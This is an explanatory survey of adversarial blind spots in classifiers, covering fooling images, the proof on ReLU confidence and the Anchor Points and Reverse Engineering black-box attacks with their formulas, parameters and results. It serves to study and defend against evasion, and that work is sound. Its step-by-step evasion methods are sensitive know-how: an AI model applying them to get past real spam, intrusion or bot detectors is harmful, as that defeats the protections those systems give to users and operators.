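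The first version needed fewer than 50 rounds of evolution to produce an image for every digit that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The images looked like static. AlexNet was harder to fool with individual pixels. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the classes was only about 22 per cent, although 45 classes had an image above 99 per cent. The median for the patterned images reached 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, about as high as for natural photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures. Some shared a feature with their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", but people wouldn't have guessed the label from most of the images.

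Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a network of this kind learns only to separate the classes. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part the training images occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it looks like none of them. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could assign such an image a low probability, but the researchers said that the models of the time couldn't do this well for large photographs.

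Some of the fooling images worked on more than one network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet have different designs and choose among 1,000 labels, yet AlexNet gave 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, so the training data, and not just the choice of model, seem to partly determine where the blind spots lie.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. This didn't help LeNet, where new fooling images still reached 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds of retraining, with fooling images making up a quarter of the training set. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 per cent, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern generator into the new class. It had learned to detect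 the generator's style, so images made in another way might still have fooled it.

This resembles an indiscriminate attack in that the search did not have to preserve an original. But it used the network's confidence scores as a guide, which are unavailable to an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, the ReLU network, becomes more certain as inputs get stranger. A ReLU network passes signals through the function max(0, t), which is zero for negative t and equals t for positive t. Combining such functions makes the network piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the score of every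 class is a linear function of the input.

Their proof follows an input x as one multiplies it by a larger and larger number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't leave a region and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the line stays in a single one. There the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α·(v_k · x) + a_k,

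where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k · x eventually overtakes the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The network turns scores into confidence by dividing e^(f_k) by the sum of the same expression over all classes, so the confidence in the leading class approaches 100 per cent. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical v_k in the same region.

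A linear classifier is the simplest case. If the two-feature classifier's confidence that an input is legitimate is 1/(1 + e^(x1 + x2 − 1.2)), that confidence is 96 per cent at (−1, −1), 99.5 per cent at (−2, −2) and over 99.99 per cent at (−5, −5), although none of the data lie near these points.

The theorem doesn't specify which class the network predicts. A small ReLU network can compute the score g(x) = |x1| + |x2| − 1, which accepts a diamond around the origin and rejects everything outside it, with confidence that grows with distance. Such a filter satisfies the theorem and has no distant blind spots. But the theorem does rule out relying on low confidence to flag strange inputs.

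It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the pixels of an image have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on four collections of images. They multiplied random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixels outside the valid range, but when they moved those pixels back into it, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of the noise images for every collection.

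Unscaled noise gave more mixed results, with average confidence between 46 and 83 per cent. But a search that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the average to about 100 per cent for all four networks. The digit network had the 46 per cent average, so random sampling alone would have greatly understated how confident it could be on such inputs.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with RBF networks, whose scores are sums of the kernel used above. If x is far enough from every training example, the confidence in each of K classes is within ε of 1/K. "Far enough" means that the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

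r² ≥ (1/γ)·log( A / log(1 + K·ε) ),

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. In the small kernel model above, without the constant b, A is 2. Any input more than about 0.39 from both examples then gets a confidence between 45 and 55 per cent. A filter still has to accept or reject it, and if it simply picks the larger number, even a tiny difference can make it accept the input.

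An extra class can give a ReLU network a similar safeguard. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes and dominates them far from the data. But this guarantee applies only at great distances, so it doesn't cover blind spots between or beside clusters of data, where most of those in the two-feature example lie.

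### Adversarial training and the space it leaves untouched

Adversarial training is a standard defence against small changes to an input. An algorithm alters each training example within a set limit to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network then learns to label the altered version correctly. This constrains the network's outputs in a small neighbourhood around each training example as well as at the example itself.

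Adversarial training can leave the rest of the space unchanged. The two-feature classifier already labels every training example correctly after any change of less than 0.1 to each feature. Adversarial training with that limit would therefore find no errors to correct, and the classifier could go on accepting 68 per cent of the square.

Zhang and colleagues studied the same limitation in image networks. For each test image, they measured the average distance to its five nearest training images, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Among images that the networks labelled correctly, attacks with small changes succeeded more often the further the image was from the training data. Overall, the attacks succeeded on 6.4 per cent of images in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 9.7 per cent in MNIST (digits), and 37.9 per cent in CIFAR-10, which also had the largest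 average distance. However, MNIST images were easier to attack than Fashion-MNIST images, even though they were on average slightly closer to their training data.

In their blind-spot attack, Zhang and colleagues first lowered the contrast of the test images by multiplying every pixel by a number slightly below 1, and in some versions added a constant, which makes the background grey. On MNIST, with a factor of 0.7 and a constant of 0.15, the network still labelled 98.1 per cent of the images correctly, against 98.2 per cent for the originals. But the success rate of attacks that make small changes to an image rose from 9.7 to 99.95 per cent. A given change is relatively larger in a fainter image, so they also tried a proportionally stricter limit on the size of the change, and the result was the same. With a factor of 0.9 and no constant, the attack succeeded on 75 per cent of images under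 the original limit but only 15 per cent under the stricter one.

It isn't clear that low density made the altered images easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues found that these images were hardly further from the training data than the originals, by the same measure they had used to link distance with vulnerability. That measure may miss a difference that matters to the network, or something other than distance may have made the images vulnerable. The researchers had also tried estimating density directly from the network's features, but this worked poorly because there were hundreds or thousands of features.

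## How are blind spots found from accept-or-reject answers alone?

An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" can find blind spots by submitting points, keeping those that the classifier accepts, and generating more points from them. Sethi and Kantardzic's Seed-Explore-Exploit framework divides this process into three phases. The attacker first finds an accepted point to start from (the seed), then uses a limited number of probes to explore how far the accepted region extends, and finally uses the results to generate a large batch of attack inputs (the exploit phase).

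The attacker knows the number of features and each one's type and range of values, but knows nothing about the kind of classifier, its parameters or its training data. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest that an attacker could learn the features from publications or by educated guessing. For a spam filter, the words in an English dictionary are an obvious guess. But in their experiments the simulated attacker received the correct features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the results don't show how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

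The probing budget is the number of probes the attacker can send before the defender notices or the attacker's resources run out. Sethi and Kantardzic assume that the final batch is much larger than this budget, because otherwise the probing wouldn't be worth the effort. Attackers get no feedback while generating the batch and have to rely on what they learned from the earlier probes.

This attacker wants accepted inputs that differ from one another. Sending the same accepted point repeatedly would work every time until the defender blacklisted it. The attacker therefore tries to find enough varied false negatives to force the defender to retrain the classifier.

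### Finding the first accepted point

An attacker in the Seed-Explore-Exploit framework can start from an accepted example, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does, but the simulated attacker had no such example and submitted random points until one was accepted. If the classifier accepts a share p of the space, this takes 1/p probes on average, or about 1.5 for the two-feature classifier, which accepts 68 per cent of the square.

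Against linear classifiers trained on ten data sets, Sethi and Kantardzic needed on average between about 3 and 50 random probes to find the points their attacks required. Both attacks need an accepted point and one also needs a rejected point, but they don't report separate counts for the two. In the three data sets with the highest counts, the classifier later accepted at least 98 per cent of the exploratory probes, so most of the random probes may have gone to finding a rejected point.

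Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied random probing as an attack in its own right. They rebuilt systems that recognise a user by face, voice, gait or touchscreen swipes. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the chance that such a system accepts a random input equals the volume of its accepted region. They estimated this volume by submitting a million random inputs for each user. One system wrongly accepted other people's real data 3 per cent of the time but accepted random inputs 78 per cent of the time, so an attacker would need fewer than two random attempts on average.

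Zhao and colleagues expect the accepted region to be larger when the user's own data vary a lot. They expect it to be smaller when other people's data vary a lot, because the classifier then learns to reject more of the space. In the 512-feature face data, the box spanned by a user's own samples filled on average about 6 × 10^-98 of the space. If a classifier accepted only that box, random probing would have no realistic chance of finding it. The classifiers usually accepted far more than that box, but the measured accepted region was zero in one of the 16 combinations of classifier and data.

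The design of the classifier can make an enormous difference, as Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, illustrate with a simple example. There are N yes-or-no features, and the training data consist of one legitimate example with every feature equal to 1 and one malicious example with every feature equal to 0. Several rules separate the two perfectly. With 21 features, random probes fare as follows:

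| Rule for accepting an input | Chance that a random probe passes | Features to change, starting from all zeros |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen feature equals 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Most features equal 1 | 1/2 | 11 |
| At least one feature equals 1 | All but 1 in 2.1 million | 1 |
| Every feature equals 1 | 1 in 2.1 million | 21 |

A targeted attacker who starts from the malicious example has to change 11 features to pass the majority rule but only one to pass the single-feature rule, so the majority rule looks much more secure by that measure. But a random probe passes either rule half the time, and Sethi and colleagues conclude that the usual argument for majority votes doesn't apply to indiscriminate attacks.

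The rule that requires every feature to equal 1 stops random seeding. With a budget of 1,000 probes, the attacker has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of seeing an acceptance. Rejections don't help the attacker, because a probe with 20 features right gets the same answer as one with none.

### The Anchor Points attack

In the Anchor Points attack, the attacker collects accepted points, called anchor points, and generates attack inputs close to them or between them. The seed is the first anchor point.

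For each probe, the attacker picks an existing anchor point at random and adds random noise to every feature. If the classifier accepts the result, it becomes another anchor point. If not, the attacker discards it. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of R_i, which Sethi and Kantardzic call the radius of the search at probe i. They set it with

R_i = (R_max − R_min)·(accepted/i) + R_min,

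where "accepted" is the number of exploratory probes accepted so far. With R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.5, the values they used, an attacker who has had 60 probes accepted by the hundredth uses a radius of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.34. If only 10 had been accepted, the radius would be 0.14. The attacker takes larger steps while the classifier is accepting most probes, and stays closer to known points when it starts rejecting them.

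The name "radius" is slightly misleading, since the noise can move a point further than R_i. At the maximum setting, the search is hardly local, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the root-mean-square difference between two values picked at random from 0 to 1 is about 0.41. The published pseudocode also has no step to keep features within their valid range, so anyone implementing it has to decide how to handle points that fall outside that range.

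When the probing budget runs out, the attacker turns to generating attack inputs. Each one starts from two randomly chosen anchor points, A and B. The attacker adds a little noise to both, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the experiments, picks a random number λ between 0 and 1, and submits

λ·A + (1 − λ)·B.

The result lies on the straight line between the two altered points. Sethi and Kantardzic took this step from SMOTE, a method that creates extra training examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones.

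Suppose the attacker in the two-feature example has found (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Noise might move these to (0.85, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.25), and combining them with λ = 0.6 gives (0.61, 0.22). The classifier accepts this point, which lies well outside the small square that holds the legitimate training data, so the attacker has found a blind spot without knowing where those data are.

A linear classifier's accepted region is convex, so interpolating between two accepted inputs always gives another accepted input, and only the added noise can cause a rejection. If the accepted region consists of separate patches, a mixture can fall between them and be rejected. For example, a classifier that accepts inputs whose two features differ by at least 0.6 accepts both (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) but rejects their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

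The attack inputs also depend on which classifier the attacker probed, so two classifiers trained on the same data can yield different attack inputs. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes this while using Anchor Points to simulate how the data reaching a classifier change once attackers adapt to it.

### The Reverse Engineering attack

An attacker with more time and a larger budget can use probes to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the classifier, and then search the surrogate instead. Choosing the probes at random is inefficient because many fall deep inside regions where the answer is already predictable. In the Reverse Engineering attack, the attacker tries to place probes near the decision boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic adapted the method for doing this from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled.

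The attack begins with one accepted point and one rejected point. Each probe then goes as follows:

1. Pick an accepted point L and a rejected point M at random from those found so far, and find their midpoint.
2. Draw a random direction v and remove the part of it that runs along the line between L and M. With u = L − M, this leaves v − [(v · u)/(u · u)]·u, which is at right angles to the line.
3. Scale the result to a random length between 0 and λ_max, and step that far from the midpoint.
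4. Submit the new point and add it to the accepted or rejected points, depending on the answer.

The boundary must cross the line between L and M, so the midpoint is a reasonable guess at its position. The sideways step spreads the probes along the boundary instead of leaving them all on one line.

In the two-feature example, take L = (0.2, 0.2) and M = (0.9, 0.8), whose midpoint is (0.55, 0.5). If the random direction is (1, 0), removing the part along the line from L to M leaves about (0.42, −0.49). Scaled to a length of 0.2, this becomes about (0.13, −0.15). The attacker adds it to the midpoint and submits about (0.68, 0.35). The features add up to about 1.03, and the classifier accepts.

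Later probes can get closer to the boundary. If we leave out the sideways step for simplicity, the midpoint of the new point (0.68, 0.35) and (0.9, 0.8) is about (0.79, 0.57), which the classifier rejects. The midpoint of (0.68, 0.35) and that rejected point is about (0.735, 0.46), which the classifier accepts. Its coordinates add up to just under 1.2, so it is almost exactly on the boundary. The algorithm doesn't always get this close so quickly, because it chooses its pairs at random.

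Sethi and Kantardzic set λ_max to 0.25 and report that changing it made little difference. This value is the length of the whole step, whereas the noise in Anchor Points applies to each feature separately. In a space with 57 features, two random points are typically about 3 units apart, so a step of 0.25 is short and the probes tend to stay near the line between the two starting points. That can be enough to learn a flat boundary, because its tilt is the same everywhere. If the boundary curves, what the attacker learns near this line may be wrong elsewhere.

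Once the probing budget is used up, the attacker trains a linear SVM on all the labelled points. This surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can run the exploration phase of Anchor Points against it for as long as they like without using any probes, and then generate attack inputs from the points it accepts. Adding more noise than in the ordinary Anchor Points attack (a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1) makes these inputs more varied. The attacker can do this because they can test the results on the surrogate and discard any it rejects.

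In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker trusts. Anchor Points relies only on points that the real classifier has accepted, while Reverse Engineering relies on an estimate of the classifier's boundary. That estimate can take the attacker further from known points, but it can also be wrong.

### Why a poor copy can be enough

An indiscriminate attacker needs the real classifier to accept most of what the surrogate accepts. It doesn't matter much if the real classifier also accepts many inputs that the surrogate rejects, because the attacker never sends those. If the attack inputs are spread evenly over the surrogate's accepted region, the share that succeed is

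(volume that both models accept) / (volume that the surrogate accepts).

Suppose an attacker on the two-feature classifier ends up with a surrogate that ignores x2 and accepts everything with x1 ≤ 0.4. It agrees with the real classifier on only 68 per cent of the square, but 95 per cent of the inputs it accepts also pass the real classifier. Another surrogate has the right slope but the wrong threshold, accepting everything with x1 + x2 ≤ 1.6. It agrees with the real classifier more often, on 76 per cent of the square, but is less useful for the attack because only 74 per cent of the inputs it accepts pass the real classifier.

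An attacker whose surrogate is too strict misses some blind spots. For instance, the surrogate that requires x1 ≤ 0.4 would never lead to (0.9, 0.1). This is a loss for an attacker who wants variety, though a smaller one than having a quarter of the inputs rejected.

Sethi and Kantardzic measured each surrogate's accuracy on the original data set, which is a poor guide to its behaviour in the empty space where many attack inputs lie. On the Qsar data set, the surrogate labelled only 42 per cent of the original examples correctly, but the real classifier accepted 99 per cent of the attack inputs. They take this as evidence that partial reverse engineering is enough. However, the same classifier had also accepted 99 per cent of the exploratory probes in the Anchor Points attack, which used no surrogate, so even a useless surrogate would have appeared to work on this data set.

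### When the attacks fail

If the accepted region is too small to find at random, the attacker can start from a legitimate example instead. But if the region fits tightly around the legitimate data, adding even a little noise to that example will move it outside the region.

Sethi and Kantardzic blame some of their weaker results on heavy-tailed features, which are usually small but occasionally very large, such as the frequency of a word in an email. Suppose that, after scaling, a word's frequency is below 0.05 in 99 per cent of emails. A value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 will exceed 0.05 95 per cent of the time. With dozens of such features, nearly every random probe describes an email in which many words are far more frequent than in real emails. They suggest that an attacker who expects heavy tails could sample accordingly, though they didn't test this.

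They offer heavy tails as an explanation for the result on the spam data set Spambase, where Reverse Engineering had its lowest success rate against a linear classifier. That can't be the whole reason, because both attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the same emails.

On the same data, a single decision tree rejected about nine in ten inputs from either attack. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute this to the tree's reliance on a few features. Their attacks add noise to every feature equally, so they can easily spoil the values the tree relies on.

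Using few features doesn't protect a classifier by itself. The earlier tree, with a single split at x1 = 0.5, accepts half of all random probes. The attacks work poorly when the tree also requires those few features to fall in narrow ranges. If it accepts an input only when two particular features both lie between 0.40 and 0.44, finding a seed takes 625 random probes on average. Even starting from an anchor point in the centre of both ranges, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves both features in range only 2.5 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the figure rises to 91 per cent. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest a smaller radius for such cases, combined with some reverse engineering. An attacker who knew which two features mattered could leave them alone and vary all the others freely.

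Another weakness of Reverse Engineering is that its linear surrogate can represent only one flat boundary. If the real classifier accepts a slab between two parallel boundaries, as in Scheirer and colleagues' experiments, the surrogate may find one side of the slab and classify everything beyond it as accepted, so all attack inputs past the far side will fail. Sethi and Kantardzic see a milder version of this problem in two data sets where a straight boundary separates the classes poorly. Anchor Points assumes nothing about the boundary's shape during exploration, and its results varied less with the type of classifier.

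### Surrogates for disguising a given input

The best-known attack of this kind in deep learning, from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017), also trains a surrogate from labels alone, but uses it to disguise inputs the attacker has already chosen. The attacker wants the smallest change to a given image that alters its label. The surrogate therefore has to show which direction leads from that image to a nearby boundary, and it doesn't matter whether the classifier accepts strange inputs elsewhere.

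In one experiment, the attacker began with 100 handwritten digits, ten of each, and had a remote network label them. The attacker trained a surrogate network on the answers and used it to create a variant of each image, raising or lowering every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how that pixel affected the surrogate's output for the assigned label. The remote network labelled the variants, and the attacker repeated the process. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The attacker then used the surrogate to alter new digits by up to 0.3 per pixel.

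This surrogate classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, but the remote network mislabelled 79 per cent of the altered ones. In a similar experiment with traffic signs, altered images from a surrogate with 60 per cent accuracy fooled the target about as often as those from surrogates with 71 per cent accuracy, or more often. An inaccurate surrogate can also be enough for targeted attacks if it gets the direction of the nearby boundary roughly right.

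Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing their queries with Gaussian noise, but the surrogates failed to learn. They think this was because noise doesn't resemble the images the classifier normally receives. An attacker who wants to disguise a real digit needs a surrogate that is informative near real digits, and random noise is far from them. An indiscriminate attacker doesn't need this and can learn about whatever part of the space the probes reach.

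*Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2018) falls somewhere between the two approaches. Its target was an online service that labels text as subjective or objective and allows 1,000 free queries a day. Shi and colleagues trained a first surrogate on 100 labelled tweets, then ran more tweets through it and sent the service only those that the surrogate classified with low confidence. After 1,007 such queries, the surrogate's labels differed from the service's on about 19 per cent of test tweets in each class. With the same number of randomly chosen queries, they differed on about 31 per cent.

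Shi and colleagues then propose using the surrogate to find existing tweets that the service probably mislabels: those that score close to the surrogate's threshold. The goal is close to that of an indiscriminate attack, because the attacker isn't trying to disguise any particular tweet. But the search covers only real text near the boundary, whereas Anchor Points and Reverse Engineering can also search where no real data exist. Shi and colleagues report no success rate for this attack because they had no independent record of the correct labels.

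## How well did these attacks work in experiments?

Sethi and Kantardzic ran the main test of the two attacks on ten data sets. Linear classifiers accepted on average 97.7 per cent of the inputs from Anchor Points and 91.2 per cent of those from Reverse Engineering. These rates are hard to interpret because some of the classifiers would probably have accepted almost any input.

Three of the data sets come from security. Spambase describes 4,600 emails, KDD99 describes 494,021 network connections, and CAPTCHA has 1,885 records of mouse movements by people and bots. The other seven are standard benchmarks on subjects such as credit, diabetes and handwritten digits. They involve no attackers, so Sethi and Kantardzic treated one class as legitimate and the other as malicious. The data sets have between 8 and 61 features, and all except KDD99 have fewer than 5,000 examples.

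In each run, the attacker sent 1,000 exploratory probes and then generated 2,000 attack inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic ran every experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

### Measuring success and variety

The effective attack rate is the share of attack inputs that the classifier accepts:

effective attack rate = (attack inputs accepted) / (attack inputs submitted).

If the classifier accepts 1,900 of the 2,000 inputs, the rate is 95 per cent. The rate doesn't measure whether those inputs would have been useful to an attacker. It can also understate the attacker's success, because an attacker who wants "any false negative" needs only one accepted input, and even a rate of 8 per cent yields 160.

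Sethi and Kantardzic also measured how much the accepted attack inputs differed from one another, in three ways:

- **Standard deviation:** how far the inputs spread around their mean.
- **Nearest-neighbour distance:** the average distance from each input to its five nearest neighbours among the accepted attack inputs.
- **Spanning-tree distance:** the average length of a link in the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the inputs.

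A batch of a few tight clusters far apart can have a large standard deviation even though most of its inputs are near copies of others. In a two-dimensional illustration, two sets of 100 points had almost the same standard deviation, but the nearest-neighbour distance was 0.071 for the scattered set and 0.017 for the tightly packed one. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, the spanning-tree distance also reflects the gaps between clusters.

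### Results against linear classifiers

The first experiments used a linear SVM as the target. The table gives the SVM's accuracy on the original data, the share of Anchor Points' exploratory probes that it accepted, and the effective attack rate of each attack. The last column is the accuracy of the Reverse Engineering surrogate on the original data. All columns after the number of features are percentages.

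| Data set | Features | Target's accuracy | Probes accepted | Anchor Points | Reverse Engineering | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits08 | 16 | 98 | 63 | 96 | 93 | 92 |
| Credit | 61 | 79 | 71 | 98 | 80 | 71 |
| Cancer | 10 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Qsar | 41 | 87 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 42 |
| Sonar | 60 | 88 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 61 |
| Theorem | 51 | 72 | 67 | 97 | 87 | 57 |
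| Diabetes | 8 | 78 | 50 | 98 | 95 | 71 |
| Spambase | 57 | 91 | 50 | 93 | 71 | 59 |
| KDD99 | 41 | 99 | 91 | 99 | 93 | 55 |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 100 | 92 | 99 | 97 | 91 |

High accuracy did not protect the classifiers. The KDD99 classifier labelled 99 per cent of the original connections correctly, yet it accepted 99 per cent of the Anchor Points inputs. It also accepted 93 per cent of the Reverse Engineering inputs, although the surrogate used to generate them was only 55 per cent accurate.

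Reverse Engineering was less reliable. On Spambase, its rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, compared with 1 point for Anchor Points. More probes raised the rate on the three data sets where the attack did worst (Credit, Theorem and Spambase), but the rate levelled off at around 85 per cent after about 1,500 probes.

In return, Reverse Engineering produced more varied inputs on every data set and by all three measures. On Spambase, for example, its nearest-neighbour distance was 2.04, against 0.96 for Anchor Points. Some of this difference comes from the extra noise that Reverse Engineering adds in its final phase. But the surrogate also seems to help, because when Sethi and Kantardzic increased the noise in Anchor Points on the same three data sets, the inputs became more varied but the success rate fell quickly.

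### Other classifiers

Sethi and Kantardzic then repeated the experiments with four non-linear classifiers: a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among the three closest examples, an SVM with an RBF kernel, a decision tree, and a random forest of 50 trees. The attacker still used a linear surrogate. The table shows the average effective attack rate over the ten data sets, with the lowest rate on any data set in brackets.

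| Target | Anchor Points | Reverse Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 97.7% (93%) | 91.2% (71%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.0% (89%) | 92.9% (78%) |
| RBF SVM | 93.0% (48%) | 85.5% (50%) |
| Decision tree | 82.8% (8%) | 62.2% (11%) |
| Random forest | 89.5% (62%) | 72.6% (27%) |

The decision tree's two lowest rates and the RBF SVM's 48 per cent all come from Spambase, the data set on which the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier were easy to attack. A test on one type of classifier would therefore have been a poor guide to the others. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi and colleagues say the low rates against decision trees need further investigation.

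The rate for Reverse Engineering, which uses a single flat boundary, fell more than the rate for Anchor Points when the target was a tree or a forest. Against the random forest, Reverse Engineering reached 27 per cent on KDD99 and 33 per cent on Credit, compared with 92 and 79 per cent for Anchor Points. It still reached at least 50 per cent in 35 of the 40 combinations of non-linear classifier and data set.

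Sethi and Kantardzic tested the attacks on classifiers whose type they didn't know. They uploaded the three security data sets to Google's Cloud Prediction API, which trained a classifier on each without disclosing its type, and attacked the resulting classifiers with 1,000 probes each. To the nearest per cent, both attacks had a success rate of 100 per cent on Spambase and KDD99. On CAPTCHA, the rates were 99 per cent for Anchor Points and 97 per cent for Reverse Engineering. The surrogate's accuracy on Spambase was 48 per cent, no better than random guessing.

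The Google test shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the type of classifier. But the researchers trained these classifiers themselves on public data, and no company was using them to keep attackers out. A spam filter in actual use might also limit the number of probes or check the sender, and this experiment included no such obstacles.

### How much did the search contribute?

Sethi and Kantardzic don't report the effective attack rate of 2,000 random inputs, which is the natural comparison for these results. That rate would be close to the share of the space that the classifier accepts.

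Their count of the random probes needed to find starting points allows a rough estimate. If the less common of the two labels covers a share p of the space, random sampling needs on average

1/(p·(1 − p)) − 1

probes to find one accepted and one rejected point. The average counts were about 43 for Cancer, 50 for Qsar and 24 for Sonar. If they cover finding both points, the less common label fills only about 2 per cent of the space for Cancer and Qsar, and 4 per cent for Sonar. As these classifiers accepted nearly all the exploratory probes, that label is presumably "malicious". Random inputs would then have succeeded 96 to 98 per cent of the time, and the attacks' rates of 98 to 100 per cent are barely an improvement.

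The same calculation makes the attacks look much more effective on other data sets. The Diabetes classifier seems to have accepted about half the space, but it accepted 98 per cent of the Anchor Points inputs and 95 per cent of the Reverse Engineering inputs. For Spambase, the less common label fills about 5 per cent of the space. That label is probably "accepted", because the classifier rejected half the exploratory probes even though they started from accepted points. If so, about 5 per cent of random inputs would have succeeded, compared with 93 per cent of the Anchor Points inputs. These estimates depend on what the counts include, and testing random inputs directly would have been easy.

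The comparison matters especially for Reverse Engineering, because its inputs were spread almost as widely as random ones. Their standard deviation was between 0.26 and 0.27 on every data set, compared with 0.29 for values chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The reported standard deviation appears to be an average per feature, since it barely changes with the number of features.

Anchor Points also had an advantage against the linear SVMs that had little to do with how well it explored. A linear SVM's accepted region is convex, so a mixture of two accepted points is also accepted. Mixing also averages out some of the added noise, and with equal weights the noise's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to about 0.07. Convexity can't fully explain the attack's success, since Anchor Points did almost as well against the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accepted region need not be convex.

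### Changing the accepted region

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach*, the group's 2018 study of defences, tests more directly how much the accepted region matters. Sethi and colleagues ran Anchor Points against an ordinary two-class classifier and a one-class SVM trained for the same task. A one-class SVM learns only from legitimate examples and tries to draw a boundary around them.

They used CAPTCHA and two artificial data sets. In the artificial data, legitimate values clustered around 0.75 on every feature and malicious values around 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective attack rates were:

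| Data | Two-class target | One-class target |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 89% | 56% |
| Artificial, 10 features | 99% | 4% |
| CAPTCHA, 26 features | 99% | 88% |

With ten artificial features, enclosing the legitimate class almost stopped the attack. This fits Sethi and colleagues' view that an indiscriminate attack is easier when the classifier treats more of the space as legitimate. In the CAPTCHA experiment, the attacker still succeeded 88 per cent of the time against a one-class method, which suggests that such methods do not always produce a tight boundary.

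The same experiment also gives some evidence that the attacks reach blind spots. Sethi and colleagues trained a separate one-class model on the legitimate data to check how many attack inputs resembled those data. For the two-class targets, it classified none of the attack inputs as legitimate on the two-feature data, 10 per cent on the ten-feature data and 1 per cent on CAPTCHA. Nearly all the attack inputs therefore differed from the legitimate examples, although the targets accepted at least 89 per cent of the attack inputs.

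Sethi and colleagues also tested their claim that majority votes don't stop indiscriminate attacks. They compared a single linear SVM with an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. Across five data sets, the effective attack rates of Anchor Points against the two differed by only about 1 percentage point on average.

They also gave the attacker an ensemble trained on the probe results and had the attacker discard any anchor point on which the ensemble's members disagreed. On all five data sets, this raised the success rate against the defender's ensemble to 99.9 per cent, from between 93 and 99.6 per cent. The filtering also made the attacks harder to notice. The share of successful inputs that caused substantial disagreement in an ensemble trained on the original data fell from between 19 and 73 per cent to between 0.2 and 22 per cent.

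Randomising the classifier's answers hindered the attacker more at first. For example, if 80 per cent of the ensemble voted to accept an input, the classifier accepted it with a probability of 80 per cent. This reduced the attacker's success rate by an average of 22.9 per cent. But an attacker who sent each exploratory probe five times, and kept only the points that were accepted every time, came within about 5 per cent of the success rate against the ensemble without randomness.

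### The blacklist simulation

To test whether variety helps an attacker get past a blacklist, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated one that recognises approximate matches. The defender recorded a first batch of 2,000 attack inputs, and the attacker, unaware of this, generated another 2,000 from the same information. The blacklist blocked any new input within a distance of

0.1·√d

of a recorded one, where d is the number of features.

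Blocking inputs close to recorded attacks stopped 45 per cent of the successful Anchor Points inputs on average, but none of the Reverse Engineering inputs on eight of the ten data sets. For the Diabetes data set, which has eight features, the blocking distance is about 0.28. The nearest-neighbour distance, one of the diversity measures, was 0.27 for Anchor Points and 0.36 for Reverse Engineering in the first experiment, so Anchor Points inputs were more likely to fall within range of a recorded attack.

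The simulation favoured the defender, who learned about every input in the first batch, whereas a real defender may discover only some of them. The attacker made no attempt to avoid the blacklist. Sethi and Kantardzic chose the blocking distance to limit false alarms and warn that a larger one would block more legitimate inputs, but they don't give the false-alarm rate. They present the simulation as an illustration of why variety matters, not as a finished defence.

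Random inputs would also have done well against the blacklist. With 16 or more features, as in eight of the ten data sets, a uniformly random point almost never falls within the blocking distance of any of 2,000 earlier ones. The blacklist may therefore have failed against Reverse Engineering as much because points in high-dimensional space tend to be far apart as because of the surrogate.

### Evidence from other groups

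All of these results for Anchor Points and Reverse Engineering come from the University of Louisville group that developed the attacks, and most are on small tables of numerical features. They don't show how well either attack would work against a large modern classifier that reads raw text, files or images. Evidence from other groups is about submitting random inputs, a simpler attack that the Louisville experiments left out.

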